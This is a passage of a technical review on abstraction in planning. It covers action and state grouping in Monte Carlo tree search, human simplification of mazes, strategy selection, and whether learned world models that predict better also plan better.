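The same reward could train a selector of abstractions if the designer also subtracted a penalty for planning time, but problems with large rewards would dominate the training. To prevent this, the designer could divide each problem's rewards by the fully merged plan's reward, which is easy to measure, although this would fail where that reward is close to zero. The divisor also affects how much planning time an improvement appears to justify, so it should reflect how much the reward matters to the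 robot's user.

### Training costs and unfamiliar problems

Most of the computation happens before the robot starts work. In the constructed example, a training run of 100,000 choices that took five seconds each would last almost six days on one computer. If a second of training reduces utility by a hundredth as much as a second of delay in operation, the total loss is 50 units. At a gain of 0.01 units per choice, the robot would make up this loss after 5,000 choices. A delivery robot might make that many in a few weeks, but a rover on a short mission might never reach that number.

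The calculation depends on the robot's problems resembling those in training. Bhatia and colleagues designed their method to be trained in a simplified simulation and then used in the real world. To imitate the differences between simulation and reality, they changed the parameters of two standard tasks. In one, an underpowered car must rock back and forth to climb a hill, and in the other, a jointed arm must swing itself upwards. The trained program did better than common fixed schedules for the rollout length. Because these were variations on familiar tasks, the result is only weak evidence of how the program would do on entirely new ones.

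A selector can respond only to changes that affect its inputs. Suppose one input records which states connect but not how likely each move is. If the weather over the satellite's targets began to change ten times as fast, this input would stay the same, even though distant blocks would no longer be worth expanding. The selector would keep choosing as before and waste planning time on them.

A poor choice does limited damage because every option still produces a plan. In the constructed table, the worst choice loses 0.10 in a crowded area and 0.09 in an empty one. The satellite can also fall back on its default actions if planning takes too long. These protections do not help if all the available abstractions leave out something important.

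The method of Forghieri, Castel and colleagues starts with large merged regions and progressively splits them while it solves the MDP. It needs no trained selector, so it can adapt to an unfamiliar problem without examples of similar ones, but the robot may have to wait while the method finds useful splits.

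## A tree search that discards its own simplifications

A trained selector can fail on problems unlike the ones it learned from. A planning program can instead evaluate a simplification while solving the current problem, using results it is already collecting. Schmöcker, Kampmann and Dockhorn (2025), in *Time-critical and confidence-based abstraction dropping methods*, tested two ways to do this in Monte Carlo tree search, a planning algorithm that estimates the value of actions by simulating what might follow them. Both methods group similar actions to get more information from each simulation, then abandon groupings that don't help. One saved time with almost no loss in quality. The other corrected very bad groupings but seldom improved on good ones.

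### How Monte Carlo tree search works

Monte Carlo tree search plans one decision at a time. It needs a simulator, which takes a state and an action and produces a possible next state and a reward. The search builds a tree of possible futures by repeating four steps:

1. Starting from the current state, it follows promising actions down the tree until it reaches a state with an untried action.
2. It tries that action and adds the resulting state to the tree.
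3. It plays on from there, usually with random actions, and adds up the rewards. This is a rollout, and its total is the return.
4. It updates the visit count and average return of every action on the path.

The agent can stop the search after any round and take the action with the best record so far, so the search is an anytime algorithm, as *Quantum-enhanced Monte Carlo Tree Search framework for combinatorial optimization problems* (2026) points out. In the first step, most versions choose the action with the highest score on this formula:

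score = average return + C × √(ln N / n)

Here N is the number of visits to the state, n is the number of times the search has tried the action there, and C is a constant. The first term favours actions that have done well, and the second favours actions with few trials.

If an action can lead by chance to thousands of different next states, this method may never visit the same one twice. It then gathers almost no information about what to do after the first step.

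### Four actions in two groups

Grouping actions lets the search pool their results. In this constructed example, modeled on one in the paper by Schmöcker and colleagues, four actions have true values of 0.2, 0.3, 1.0 and 1.1. Each simulated return differs from the true value by a random error with a standard deviation of 0.5. The search groups action 1 with action 2, and action 3 with action 4.

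After ten simulations of each action, the average for a single action has a standard error of 0.16. The average for a pair uses twenty results, so its standard error is 0.11. The pairs average about 0.25 and 1.05, so forty simulations are plenty to show which pair is better.

But the search also uses the pooled numbers in its scores. With C = 1, actions 3 and 4 both score 1.05 + √(ln 40 / 20) = 1.48. Their scores stay identical however long the search runs, so the search chooses between them at random and earns 1.05 on average instead of 1.10.

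Suppose the search has 400 simulations and, for simplicity, divides them equally among the actions it is still considering.

| Strategy | Simulations of action 4 | Chance of choosing action 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Never group | 100 | 92% |
| Keep the groups to the end | 100 or more | 50% |
| Drop the groups after 40 simulations, then compare only actions 3 and 4 | 190 | 97% |

A real search would gain less from dropping the groups, because the scoring formula gradually moves simulations away from actions 1 and 2 even without grouping.

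### How a search finds its groups

If actions 3 and 4 had exactly the same value, grouping them would do no harm. OGA-UCT, which Anand and colleagues introduced in 2016, therefore groups two actions at the same depth only if they have the same immediate reward and the same probability of leading to each group of next states. It updates the groups as the tree grows.

Strict conditions miss many valid groupings. In problems with many chance outcomes, the simulations will rarely have produced the same set of next states for two equivalent actions. Groups of states are even harder to find, because every action in one state needs a match in the other. If each of ten actions had an independent 80 per cent chance of a match, all ten would match 11 per cent of the time. *Discovering State Equivalences in UCT Search Trees By Action Pruning* (2025) tackles this problem by pruning actions.

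Schmöcker and colleagues loosened the conditions with two tolerances. Rewards may differ by up to ε_a, and the differences in transition probabilities may add up to at most ε_t. If action 3 leads to two groups of states with probabilities 0.7 and 0.3, and action 4 leads to the same groups with probabilities 0.6 and 0.4, the differences add up to 0.2. The sum can't exceed 2, so a search with ε_t = 2 ignores where actions lead.

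A simpler kind of merging combines nodes that represent the same state but lie on different paths. One version of *Graph-Based Stochastic Power-UCT* (2026) shares results between such nodes even when they are at different depths. This can create loops in the graph, so the program stops every simulation at a fixed depth.

### Splitting groups gradually

Hostetler, Fern and Dietterich (2015), in *Progressive Abstraction Refinement for Sparse Sampling*, start with very coarse groups and split them as the search continues. They use a problem about money to explain why. At each step, the agent can save, which earns 1, or borrow, which earns 2 but costs 3 after four steps. It can also invest, which earns nothing at first but lets it sell within the next four steps, at a price that varies randomly from −4 to 4.

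Investing is nearly always best, provided the agent waits for a good price. A search that groups all states at the same depth can't make the sale depend on the price, so it values the sale at the average price of 0 and ranks saving twice, for a total of 2, above investing. A search that keeps all nine prices separate can find the right plan, but with three choices per step, looking four steps ahead creates about (3 × 9)⁴ = 531,441 branches instead of 3⁴ = 81. If time runs out before the search has explored enough branches, the agent may borrow because the search has not yet reached the repayment.

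The program first puts all the outcomes of each action in one group. It then repeatedly splits groups in two, starting near the top of the tree. If it runs to the end, it separates all the states and has the same accuracy guarantee and worst-case number of samples as the ungrouped method it builds on.

The coarsest grouping did better than full detail on five of the six test problems, all except the money problem. But it stopped improving too early on that problem and on a large race track. Gradual splitting did best on the money problem and two race tracks, and matched the coarsest grouping on the other three.

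Hostetler and colleagues also compared two ways to split a group. One divided it at random, and the other used the search's own bounds on values to separate states that seemed to need different actions. The two did equally well in these tests.

### Shrinking the distance between grouped states

Dividing groups on a schedule treats important and trivial differences alike. In *Monte Carlo Tree Search With Iteratively Refining State Abstractions* (2021), Sokota, Ho and colleagues instead measure the distance between states. When a simulation produces a new state, their program finds the nearest state that the same action has already led to. If the distance is below a threshold, the program continues from the old state and discards the new one. Otherwise it adds the new state to the tree.

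The threshold shrinks each time the program reuses an old state. In one experiment the threshold was n^(−0.1), where n is the number of uses, so it halved after 1,024 uses.

The method works only if its measure of distance between states reflects what matters. In one test, an agent had to jump from one platform to another without falling into the gap, and never moved exactly as far as it intended. The method did better than a common alternative that counts visits to decide when to add states, but it did much worse when its distance measure could not separate states in the gap from states on a platform.

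The comparison gave both methods the same number of rounds, which Sokota and colleagues admit is not always fair. Their method has to generate a new state and search for its nearest neighbour at every step down the tree. They proved that its estimates converge to the correct values when the agent follows a fixed policy, but the proof does not guarantee that a search will find the best action.

### Dropping every group at once

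Xu, Hurtado-Grueso and colleagues (2022), in *Elastic Monte Carlo Tree Search with State Abstraction for Strategy Game Playing*, describe a search that uses groups for its first part and then abandons all of them. They tested it in *Kill the King*, a game in which two players command small armies, against an opponent that used a similar search without groups.

| When the program dropped its groups | Wins with 4 units | Wins with 7 units | Wins with 10 units |
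|---|---|---|---|
| At the start (no grouping) | 47.4% | 49.0% | 49.0% |
| Halfway through | 51.6% | 52.8% | 55.3% |
| Never | 39.0% | 38.8% | 40.0% |

Keeping the groups to the end clearly did harm. Xu and colleagues attribute this to a search being unable to tell grouped actions apart when it has to choose one, as with actions 3 and 4 in the constructed example. The evidence that temporary grouping helps is weaker, because the gains of 4 to 6 percentage points are about as large as the standard deviation between repeated runs.

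Part of the program's lead over the opponent came from settings other than grouping, because Xu and colleagues had tuned the two programs separately. With ten units and no grouping, the program still won 49.0 per cent of games and lost 38.8 per cent.

A single drop point is also hard to choose, because the program must keep its groups long enough to benefit from them and still have time to compare the actions within each group. Dropping the groups also changes how much the search explores. In the constructed example, every action loses the visits it shared with its partner, so the second term of its score rises from 0.43 to 0.61. The search then spends more simulations on actions 1 and 2, which it had already found to be poor.

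### When to stop looking for groups

Looking for groups takes time, and some problems have few. The time-critical method of Schmöcker and colleagues measures how much grouping shrinks the tree with a compression rate, the number of nodes divided by the number of groups. An ungrouped node counts as a group of one, so a tree with no larger groups has a rate of 1. The method calculates one rate for states and one for actions, and uses the higher.

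After a quarter of the planned rounds, the program checks the rate every ten rounds. If the rate is below 1.01, it stops looking for groups and continues as an ordinary search.

The method saved the most time on Earth Observation, a problem much like the satellite problem in the previous section. With 2,000 rounds per decision, it cut the average decision time by 31 per cent, from 184.6 to 127.2 milliseconds, and left the average return at −7.68. It cut the time by between 6 and 14 per cent on five of the other twelve problems and made little difference on the other seven. It did not clearly lower the return on any of the thirteen problems.

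It sometimes did worse with only 100 rounds per decision, because the first check came before the program had time to form any groups.

The compression rate also doesn't depend on where the groups are in the tree. Suppose a tree has 2,000 action nodes, and the only group contains ten actions available in the current state. The rate is then 2,000 / 1,991, or about 1.005, so the program would drop a group that is directly relevant to the decision. Nothing in the tests suggests that this happened often.

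### Letting an action leave its group

In the second method, confidence-based abstraction dropping, the program keeps building groups throughout the search but decides separately for each action whether to use its group's results. It stops using them when the action's own results seem more reliable, and can use them again later if the evidence changes.

Let Q be the action's own average return and G the average for its group. From the spread of the action's returns, the program calculates an approximate confidence interval from Q − r to Q + r. It drops the grouping for that action if

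r/2 < min(|G − (Q − r)|, |G − (Q + r)|)

The right-hand side is the distance from the group's average to the nearer end of the interval. The action therefore leaves if the group's average lies outside the interval by more than a quarter of the interval's width.

Suppose a very coarse grouping puts all four actions of the constructed example together, with an average of 0.65. After 68 simulations of action 4, its average is 1.10 and a 90 per cent confidence interval runs from 1.00 to 1.20, so r is 0.10. The group's average is 0.35 below the interval's lower end, which is more than r/2 = 0.05, so action 4 leaves the group. With the same averages, eight simulations would have been enough to separate it.

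The printed formula needs one correction. If G is almost equal to Q and the interval is wide, both ends are far from G, so the formula removes the action from a group that it matches. Schmöcker and colleagues can't have intended this, because they state that the program never drops a group at a confidence level of 100 per cent, where the interval is infinitely wide. The rule makes sense if it applies only when G lies outside the interval.

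### Why noise limits the rule

The rule takes far more simulations to correct a small error. If action 4 shares a group only with action 3, the group's average is 1.05, which is 0.05 below action 4's own average. The interval must shrink until r is below 0.033, which takes 609 simulations of action 4 at the 90 per cent level. A search with 400 simulations in total would never reach that number, so it would keep choosing between actions 3 and 4 at random. Dropping all groups after 40 simulations would work much better in this case.

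A confidence level of 50 per cent reduces the requirement to 103 simulations, but actions will more often leave good groups because of chance variation in their results.

In the main experiments, returns were noisy and the rule seldom removed an action from its group, even at the 50 per cent level. The table shows average returns on four of the thirteen problems, where higher is better. For methods that use groups, each figure is the best result from several tolerance settings.

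| Problem | No groups | Groups kept | All dropped at 25% | All dropped at 50% | All dropped at 75% | Confidence rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperative Recon | 6.7 | 14.2 | 7.4 | 9.4 | 12.0 | 14.3 |
| Navigation | −20.9 | −11.2 | −12.5 | −12.3 | −12.6 | −11.1 |
| Skills Teaching | 27.2 | 65.6 | 50.9 | 59.5 | 65.4 | 63.2 |
| Manufacturer | −1,235.7 | −1,128.4 | −1,212.4 | −1,204.0 | −1,181.7 | −1,127.5 |

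In Cooperative Recon, a robot looks for signs of life on another planet. Grouping more than doubled its return, but dropping all groups a quarter of the way through the search removed almost all the gain. The confidence rule avoided this loss by keeping the groups. Across the thirteen problems, it never improved on keeping the groups throughout the search.

These results seem to contradict those from *Kill the King*, where keeping the groups was the worst option. The results probably differ because the groups were less accurate in that game. Xu and colleagues had too few samples to form accurate groups with so many possible moves. Schmöcker and colleagues got their best results with tolerances close to zero, so their groups introduced little error that dropping them could remove.

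### When the confidence rule helped

To give the rule a better chance, Schmöcker and colleagues reduced the noise by repeating each rollout ten times and using the average, and by shortening the rollouts in most problems. In the constructed example, averaging ten rollouts would cut the number of results needed to separate actions 3 and 4 from 609 to 61. But 61 averages take 610 rollouts, so the total work would be about the same.

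A later test used the coarsest groups the settings allowed. In SysAdmin, where the agent keeps a network of computers running, the average return was 230 with these groups, 337 with the rule at the 50 per cent level, and 364 with no groups. The rule greatly improved returns on all thirteen problems, but a search without groups did better still on every one.

The rule was more useful when the groups were already fairly good. With the best settings for each method, the search's return on SysAdmin was 385 when it kept its groups and 396 when it used the rule at the 90 per cent level. Schmöcker and colleagues also report gains on Game of Life and Skills Teaching, but the confidence intervals for those comparisons overlap. On Manufacturer, dropping all groups three-quarters of the way through did clearly better than the rule, with a return of −841 against −880.

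Overall, a fixed drop point is the riskier choice. On about half the problems, at least one of the three drop points made the result significantly worse, and the best point varied by problem. The confidence level made much less difference.

### What a search can learn about its own groups

Judging an abstraction with the confidence rule requires no reference model, expert or collection of solved problems. An earlier form of the idea appears in Tree Learning Search, a 2011 method by Van den Broeck and Driessens. According to Hostetler and colleagues, it splits a group of actions when the results within the group vary widely. Schmöcker and colleagues apply a similar test to each action separately and let the action return to its group.

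Grouping is supposed to save simulations, but the search has to try actions 3 and 4 many times each to find out whether they differ, and after that it has little need for the group. Most actions deep in the tree never get enough visits for the search to tell. With coarse groups and a 90 per cent confidence level, between 5 and 48 per cent of grouped actions at the top of the tree had left their groups by the end of the search. From the third level down, the figure was below 4 per cent on every problem.

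The rule also tests whether an estimate is accurate, not whether it leads to a better decision. Actions 1 and 2 differ by 0.1, as do actions 3 and 4, so with enough simulations the rule would separate actions 1 and 2 too. That would not improve the decision, because both are far worse than the alternatives. The search limits this waste by visiting poor actions less often.

Finally, an action's average return reflects whatever the search tried after it, including poor choices. So the confidence interval may be centred too low, although it is supposed to contain the action's value if the agent acts optimally from then on. The statistics also leave out anything missing from the simulator, such as brain damage in the cardiac-arrest example.

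### Methods that don't need to drop groups

A few months later, Schmöcker, Dockhorn and Rosenhahn found a simpler way to separate actions 3 and 4 (*Investigating Intra-Abstraction Policies For Non-exact Abstraction Algorithms*, 2025). Their search chooses a group by its pooled results, then an action within that group by each action's own results. In the constructed example, it would quickly settle on the better pair and then gradually on action 4, without dropping the group.

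They proved that this search converges on the best action, but only for the case where all the actions in each group are available in the same state. They tested the method on fourteen problems. On eight, it did clearly better than random choice within groups for at least one search length, and on the other six it did about equally well. It added almost no running time.

*AUPO -- Abstracted Until Proven Otherwise* (Schmöcker, Dockhorn and Rosenhahn, 2025) groups actions only after an ordinary search has finished. It starts by treating all the actions available in the current state as equivalent, then separates two actions if their rewards differ clearly in average or spread at any of the first few steps. Pooling the actions that are not separated counteracts the optimizer's curse.

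Looking at rewards step by step can reveal differences that are hard to see in the total. In SysAdmin, rebooting the central computer prevents a rare failure that would spread to many others. The rewards three steps later therefore vary less than they do after rebooting an outer computer. On eleven of fourteen problems, AUPO did clearly better than ordinary search for at least one search length. It has to visit each action many times, and it would work less well in a game where the only reward is a win or a loss at the end.

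*Grouping Nodes With Known Value Differences* (Schmöcker, Dockhorn and Rosenhahn, 2025), a third paper by the same authors, avoids the error instead of correcting it. Suppose actions 3 and 4 lead to the same next state, but action 4 earns exactly 0.1 more immediate reward. The search can add 0.1 to every return from action 3, pool these with the returns from action 4, and subtract 0.1 when it scores action 3. Grouping the two actions then introduces no error, even though their values differ. This method did better than exact grouping on most problems without chance outcomes. On problems with chance outcomes, it seldom did better than grouping that allows small errors.

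## How people simplify a maze before planning

People leave out details when they plan, too. Someone crossing a cluttered room notices the table in the way but may not notice the lamp in the corner. In *People construct simplified mental representations to plan*, Ho, Abel and colleagues (2022) proposed that people keep the details that improve the plan and ignore the rest. Their maze experiments with 825 people largely support this as a description of what people notice. The proposal is less convincing as an account of how people choose what to notice, because finding the best simplification takes far more work than planning with every detail.

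### The value of a simplified maze

In a maze, a simplified representation is a subset of the obstacles. Ho and colleagues define its value as

VOR(c) = U(π_c) − |c|

where c is the set of obstacles the person includes, π_c is the best plan for a maze with only those obstacles, U(π_c) is the utility of following that plan in the real maze, and |c| is the number of obstacles in the set. The real maze serves as the reference model, so a simplification gets no credit for a route that only looks short. Unlike the value of computation, the formula subtracts a penalty for detail and none for delay.

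In this constructed maze, S is the start, G is the goal, and A, B and C are obstacles. The person can move one square at a time, up, down, left or right.

```
.  .  B  .  C
.  .  A  .  .
S  .  A  .  G
.  .  A  .  .
.  .  .  .  .
```

As in Ho and colleagues' model, the first step subtracts 1 point, and each later step subtracts 1 per cent less than the one before. The eight-step route under A is therefore worth −7.7. A plan that runs into an ignored obstacle repeats the blocked move for ever and is worth −100.

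| Obstacles included | Plan | Utility in the real maze | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Straight ahead, into A | −100 | −100 |
| B | Straight ahead, into A | −100 | −101 |
| A | Over or under A, at random | −53.9 | −54.9 |
| A and B | Under A | −7.7 | −9.7 |
| A, B and C | Under A | −7.7 | −10.7 |

The three remaining subsets contain C, and each is worth 1 point less than the same subset without C. The best choice is to include A and B. B lies far from the best route, but a person who ignores B will think the route over A is just as good as the route under A.

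Ho and colleagues assume that people usually pick the most valuable subset but sometimes pick another. With their setting for this randomness, an advantage of 1 point makes a subset about 22,000 times as likely to be picked, so the model predicts that nearly everyone will include A and B and ignore C. An extended version of the model lets people revise the subset as they plan. It makes more graded predictions, because an obstacle that matters for only a few moves receives less attention.

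### What people noticed and remembered

In the first experiment, 161 people each solved twelve mazes on an 11-by-11 grid. Every maze had a cross of black walls at its centre and seven blue obstacles that changed from maze to maze. After reaching the goal, participants rated how aware they had been of each obstacle, and the researchers converted the ratings to a scale from 0 to 1. When the model's predicted probability of including an obstacle was one standard deviation higher, awareness was 0.13 higher on average.

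Participants in that experiment could see the obstacles while moving, so their ratings might reflect what they noticed as they moved rather than how they planned. In the second experiment, with 162 people, the obstacles disappeared at the first move. The effect was 0.115, or 0.106 when the questions came after only two steps.

A third experiment, with 156 people, used mazes with obstacles like B, which affect the choice of route but lie far from the best one. Half of the participants took a memory test in which they saw two obstacles and had to say which had been in the maze. An increase of one standard deviation in the model's prediction nearly doubled the odds of a correct answer.

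In the last two experiments, with 167 and 179 people, each obstacle stayed hidden until the participant pointed at it with the mouse. Here the same increase at least doubled the odds that someone would uncover an obstacle. When Ho and colleagues fitted the extended model's settings to each measure separately, it explained 30 to 87 per cent of the variation between obstacles.

### Rival explanations

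People may notice an obstacle because it stands out visually or because they have just moved past it. To test these explanations, Ho and colleagues showed new participants the same mazes for as long as the original participants had studied them, but asked them only to watch for a red dot. Other participants followed a trail of markers along an original participant's path, so they made the same moves without planning them.

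The model still helped predict the planners' answers after the researchers accounted for the answers of these two groups. In the third experiment's mazes, its coefficient for memory accuracy fell only from 0.65 to 0.58, but the one for awareness fell from 0.175 to 0.054. Much of the link with awareness could therefore come from looking at the maze or moving through it, so the memory test is stronger evidence about planning.

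Ho and colleagues also compared the model with ten other predictors. Six described an obstacle's position or when the person passed it. Two came from search algorithms that simulate moves through the full maze, on the theory that people notice the obstacles their imagined moves run into. The last two came from a theory about how people remember which places tend to follow which.

In the memory test, removing the value-guided model worsened a standard measure of fit by 112 points, while removing any other predictor worsened it by at most 6. But in the first experiment, Ho and colleagues found that an obstacle's distance from the path taken mattered more than the model. Removing distance worsened the fit by 1,080 points, compared with 499 for the model. The model does best in mazes built to separate an obstacle's relevance from its distance. In ordinary mazes, relevant obstacles are often close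 to the path, so distance alone predicts a good deal.

People are also less selective than the model implies. In *How attention simplifies mental representations for planning* (2026), da Silva Castanheira, He and colleagues reanalysed data from the first two experiments and ran a new one with eye tracking. They found that people who noticed one obstacle tended to notice its neighbours too, even irrelevant ones. A version of the model that averages each obstacle's predicted relevance with that of obstacles within three squares fitted all three data sets better than the original. In the new experiment, the averaging gave no advantage when the relevant obstacles were mostly on one side of the maze, because people then came closer to the original model's predictions.

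It is unclear whether following the model helps people to plan. Participants in the study by da Silva Castanheira and colleagues solved mazes faster when their awareness departed further from the original model. One possible reason is that the layout of a maze affects both speed and attention. The mazes were also easy. Participants solved 95 per cent of them in under 20 seconds and by a route close to the best one, so a better simplification could not have improved the result much.

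### The cost of finding the best simplification

A maze with n obstacles has 2^n possible subsets of obstacles. For the seven obstacles in the experiments, Ho and colleagues computed a plan for each of the 128 subsets and evaluated it in the real maze. Leaving out an obstacle does not remove any squares from the grid, so computing each plan takes roughly as much work as planning with all seven. The search therefore takes more than a hundred times as long as planning once with the full maze. With twenty obstacles, there would be over a million subsets.

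One of the subsets is the full maze, so the search includes the calculation it is supposed to avoid. Xiang and Poh had the same problem with their library of medical models, because a program would have had to solve every model before choosing one.

Adding one obstacle at a time would require at most 29 plans for seven obstacles, which is still many more than one. This method can also fail. If the route over A in the constructed maze were slightly shorter than the route under it, a person who knew only about A would always walk into B. Neither obstacle would be worth adding alone, so the search would stop with an empty maze.

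Ho and colleagues use their procedure to work out what an ideal planner would include, and state that it is not a model of how people think. They leave it to later research to find the method people use. Such a standard can be useful even if nobody computes it. For example, *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (2025) extends the approach to driving and works backwards from people's behaviour to what they tend to overlook. However, the standard doesn't provide a quick way to find a good simplification.

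### Learning which simplification to use

Lieder and Griffiths (2017), in *Strategy Selection as Rational Metareasoning*, propose that people learn in advance to predict, from easily visible features of a problem, how well each mental strategy will do and how long it will take. People then choose the strategy with the highest predicted reward after subtracting a penalty for the time it takes.

Each prediction is a weighted sum of the features, so it takes very little time to compute. The model sets the value of time to what the person could otherwise earn, estimated from average earnings so far. It also sometimes tries strategies with uncertain predictions, because a person who always used the strategy that looked best might never discover a better one.

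Lieder and Griffiths tested this by teaching 100 people two ways to sort a list of numbers. One was faster for short or nearly sorted lists, and the other for long lists in nearly reverse order. Participants practised on lists of up to 32 numbers and then chose a method for lists of up to 64. Of the participants, 83 per cent chose the second method more often where it was faster, compared with about 71 per cent in simulations of the model. Theories in which people learn only which method works best on average did not predict this pattern.

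People also learned how much thinking was worthwhile. In another experiment, 100 participants chose among gambles in a game where studying the payoffs took more time than it was worth. The share of choices in which they looked at any payoff fell from 37 to 19 per cent, and they earned more points per second. In a later experiment, low-stakes gambles were the only way to earn points, and participants gradually studied them more.

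These experiments involved choosing among a few strategies, whereas a maze with seven obstacles has 128 possible subsets of obstacles. To plan a route through a new maze this way, a person would need a general rule, such as including whatever lies on the straight line to the goal. In the constructed maze, a person following that rule would include A but miss B.

Mills, Gershman and Tenenbaum (2025), in *Strategy selection in complex tasks*, propose that people choose a simplification by combining learning with limited evaluation on the spot. People use experience to narrow the options to a few promising simplifications, which they can compare before acting. The researchers tested this idea with a video game in which players cross a grid of moving coloured tiles and must obey complicated rules about the order of colours. Players quickly found simplifications such as stepping only on red tiles,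 and changed them when others began to work better. Mills and colleagues report that their combined account fitted this behaviour best. Their abstract gives no participant numbers or effect sizes, so it is hard to judge how strong the evidence is for this account over learning alone.

There is also evidence that people learn how much detail to use. In *What Is Worth Representing?*, Dai, Gopnik and colleagues (2026) asked 70 people to work out how changing one flask's temperature, colour or weight affected other flasks. Before each test, participants chose coarse, medium or fine observations. Fine observations distinguished more values but were noisier, and medium ones were enough for the goals. Over four tasks, the share of medium choices rose from 35 to 46 per cent, while coarse choices fell from 25 to 17 per cent.

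People who chose medium more often also achieved more goals, though the correlation was weak (0.24). Some participants may simply have preferred the middle of three options. The experiment also provides little evidence about saving time, because fine observations were worse due to noise, and people took about 7.5 seconds to decide at every level.

### Building the model while planning

People may simplify a maze while they plan, rather than beforehand. *"Just in Time" World Modeling Supports Human Planning and Reasoning* (Chen, Cheyette and colleagues, 2026) proposes that a person starts with almost no obstacles in mind, plans a route and imagines following it. Before each imagined step, the person checks the next square in the real scene. If an obstacle is in the way, the person adds it to their mental map and plans again from there. The person gradually forgets obstacles that have not mattered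 for a while.

In the constructed maze, the first plan goes straight towards the goal and runs into A. The person adds A and plans again, and the routes over and under it now look equally short. Half the time, the person picks the route under A and reaches the goal without considering B. The other half, the person picks the route over A, runs into B, adds B and makes a third plan. The person therefore makes two or three plans, rather than one for each of the eight subsets, and includes 1.5 obstacles on average rather than two.

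The method doesn't need to score simplifications because an obstacle can never shorten a route. If the shortest route in a simplified maze turns out to be clear, it is also the shortest in the full maze from the point where the person last planned. This reasoning doesn't apply to a missing detail that could improve the plan, such as a hidden shortcut, because the imagined route might never come near it.

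Chen and colleagues compared the just-in-time method with three others on 40 randomly generated mazes, scoring each on route length, computation and the number of obstacles stored. The just-in-time method had the best total score for most weightings of the three measures. But when computation was weighted heavily and storage lightly, planning with every obstacle was better because it avoids repeated planning. An agent with little time but plenty of memory may therefore do best not to simplify mazes like these.

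Chen and colleagues also reanalysed the experiments of Ho and colleagues. For one memory test, the predictions of the just-in-time and value-guided models correlated with people's answers at 0.95 and 0.93, and with each other at 0.95. The data show that people remember obstacles that affect their route, but aren't enough to determine how people select those obstacles.

The just-in-time model was better at predicting which hidden obstacles people would uncover with the mouse. Its correlations were 0.88 and 0.95, compared with 0.65 and 0.74. But this task suits the model, because people had to discover the obstacles one by one and could not have known beforehand which would matter.

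In a better test, people predicted where a ball would land after falling through a set of obstacles. Some obstacles were certain or likely to touch the ball but didn't affect where it landed. Others had a large effect, but the ball hit them only about half the time. People remembered the first kind better, as the just-in-time model predicts, while the value-guided model predicts the opposite. Across obstacles, memory correlated at 0.84 with the just-in-time model's predictions and at −0.65 with the value-guided model's.

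In that task at least, people remembered what their imagined ball hit, whether or not it affected the answer. This reopens the possibility that people notice obstacles as a by-product of simulation, an explanation that Ho and colleagues had tested and found inadequate. The search algorithms in their test simulated moves with every obstacle already in place, whereas the just-in-time model adds an obstacle only when the simulation runs into it.

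Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their tasks were simple. The scenes stayed still and in view, and only nearby objects could affect each other, so a quick look ahead was enough. They suggest that people in familiar places may combine this method with learned knowledge, for example by recalling a few useful landmarks before planning a route through their home town.

### Time pressure

None of these experiments shows whether people simplify a maze more when they have less time. In the first experiment of Ho and colleagues, participants lost a bonus of ten cents if they waited more than five seconds before their first move. In the second, they had sixty seconds. The model predicted awareness slightly better in the first experiment, but the time limit may not be the reason, because the obstacles stayed visible in the first experiment and disappeared in the second. Ho and colleagues list the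 effect of time among the questions for future work.

The best evidence on time pressure comes from choices between gambles. In a 1988 experiment by Payne, Bettman and Johnson, people had either fifteen seconds to choose or no time limit. With the limit, they focused more on the most probable outcome. Lieder and Griffiths later simulated the experiment, and their model reproduced this shift, as one would expect if people weigh the quality of a choice against the time it takes.

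A similar experiment with mazes could also help distinguish the two accounts of how people simplify. If people add obstacles as they imagine a route, those with only two seconds should mostly remember obstacles near the start, because they will not have imagined much more of the route. If people select obstacles by value, they should drop the least useful ones first, wherever they are in the maze.

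## Learned world models and quality measures that need no expert

Ho and colleagues could score any simplified maze by trying its plan in the real one. A robot that learns a model of its surroundings from video has no exact model to compare against, and no expert can fill in the numbers for it. Its builders usually judge the model by how accurately it predicts what happens next. Cheung and He (2026), in *One-Step Prediction Fidelity Is a Poor Proxy for Planning Performance*, tested whether models that predict better also plan better. In one environment, prediction error fell by 93 per cent with no detectable gain in planning. Other automatic measures come with mathematical guarantees, but the guarantees are often too weak to help with a real choice.

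### A model that predicts its own summaries

Cheung and He studied LeWorldModel, a neural network with a joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA). An encoder turns each image into a short list of numbers, called a latent state, and a predictor uses that state and an action to predict the next latent state. The network never has to predict the image itself, so the encoder can leave out details, which makes the latent state a learned abstraction. Training also pushes the latent states to spread out, because prediction would be trivial if the encoder gave every image the same one.

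To plan, a program samples many sequences of actions and uses the predictor to find the ones that should end closest to a goal. It then samples new sequences similar to the best ones and repeats the process a few times. It carries out the start of the best sequence, then plans again.

The tests used three simulated environments. In PushT, the agent pushes a block around a flat surface. In TwoRoom, it moves between two rooms through a doorway. In OGBench-Cube, a robot arm handles objects in three dimensions.

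Latent states have a different scale in each model, so the distance between a predicted state and the actual one can't be compared across models. Cheung and He therefore trained a decoder network to estimate physical quantities, such as positions and angles, from the latent states of real images. They then froze the decoder and applied it to predicted latent states. The error on real images comes from the encoder and decoder, and any additional error on predicted states comes from the predictor.

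To change the prediction error, they trained existing models for five more epochs (passes through the data). One version kept the original training objective, and the other was also trained to output the physical state. They trained each version with three random seeds, then ran every resulting model on the same 50 planning tasks under three further seeds, for a total of 450 attempts per version.

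### One clear effect out of six

| Environment | Extra training | Change in prediction error | Change in planning success, in percentage points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| TwoRoom | Original objective | −93.1% | −0.7 (−4.2 to +3.1) |
| TwoRoom | With physical state | −91.8% | −0.4 (−3.6 to +2.9) |
| PushT | With physical state | −42.2% | +3.6 (−0.2 to +7.6) |
| PushT | Original objective | −39.7% | +4.9 (+1.1 to +8.9) |
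| OGBench-Cube | With physical state | −1.0% | +2.0 (−2.2 to +6.0) |
| OGBench-Cube | Original objective | −0.3% | +1.1 (−4.7 to +6.7) |

Only one of the six intervals excludes zero, and that effect is positive. This is not strong evidence on its own, because there is a 26 per cent chance of at least one of six independent 95 per cent intervals excluding zero by luck. Cheung and He also warn that three training seeds are too few for well-calibrated intervals.

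The TwoRoom result is more informative. Prediction error fell by more than 90 per cent, but the interval rules out a gain of much more than 3 points, even though the original model failed on between 12 and 18 per cent of the tasks.

Comparisons across environments are less reliable because success rates started at different levels, and a percentage cut in error means something different when the state has two dimensions instead of nine. In OGBench-Cube, the predictor did worse than assuming that everything keeps moving at the same speed. Only 0.3 per cent of the measured error there came from the predictor, so that environment provides little evidence about the value of better prediction.

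Adding the task of reporting the physical state made no detectable difference beyond the effect of extra training. Without a comparison with the version that kept the original objective, the added task would have appeared to cut prediction error in TwoRoom by more than 90 per cent.

### Whether the gains level off

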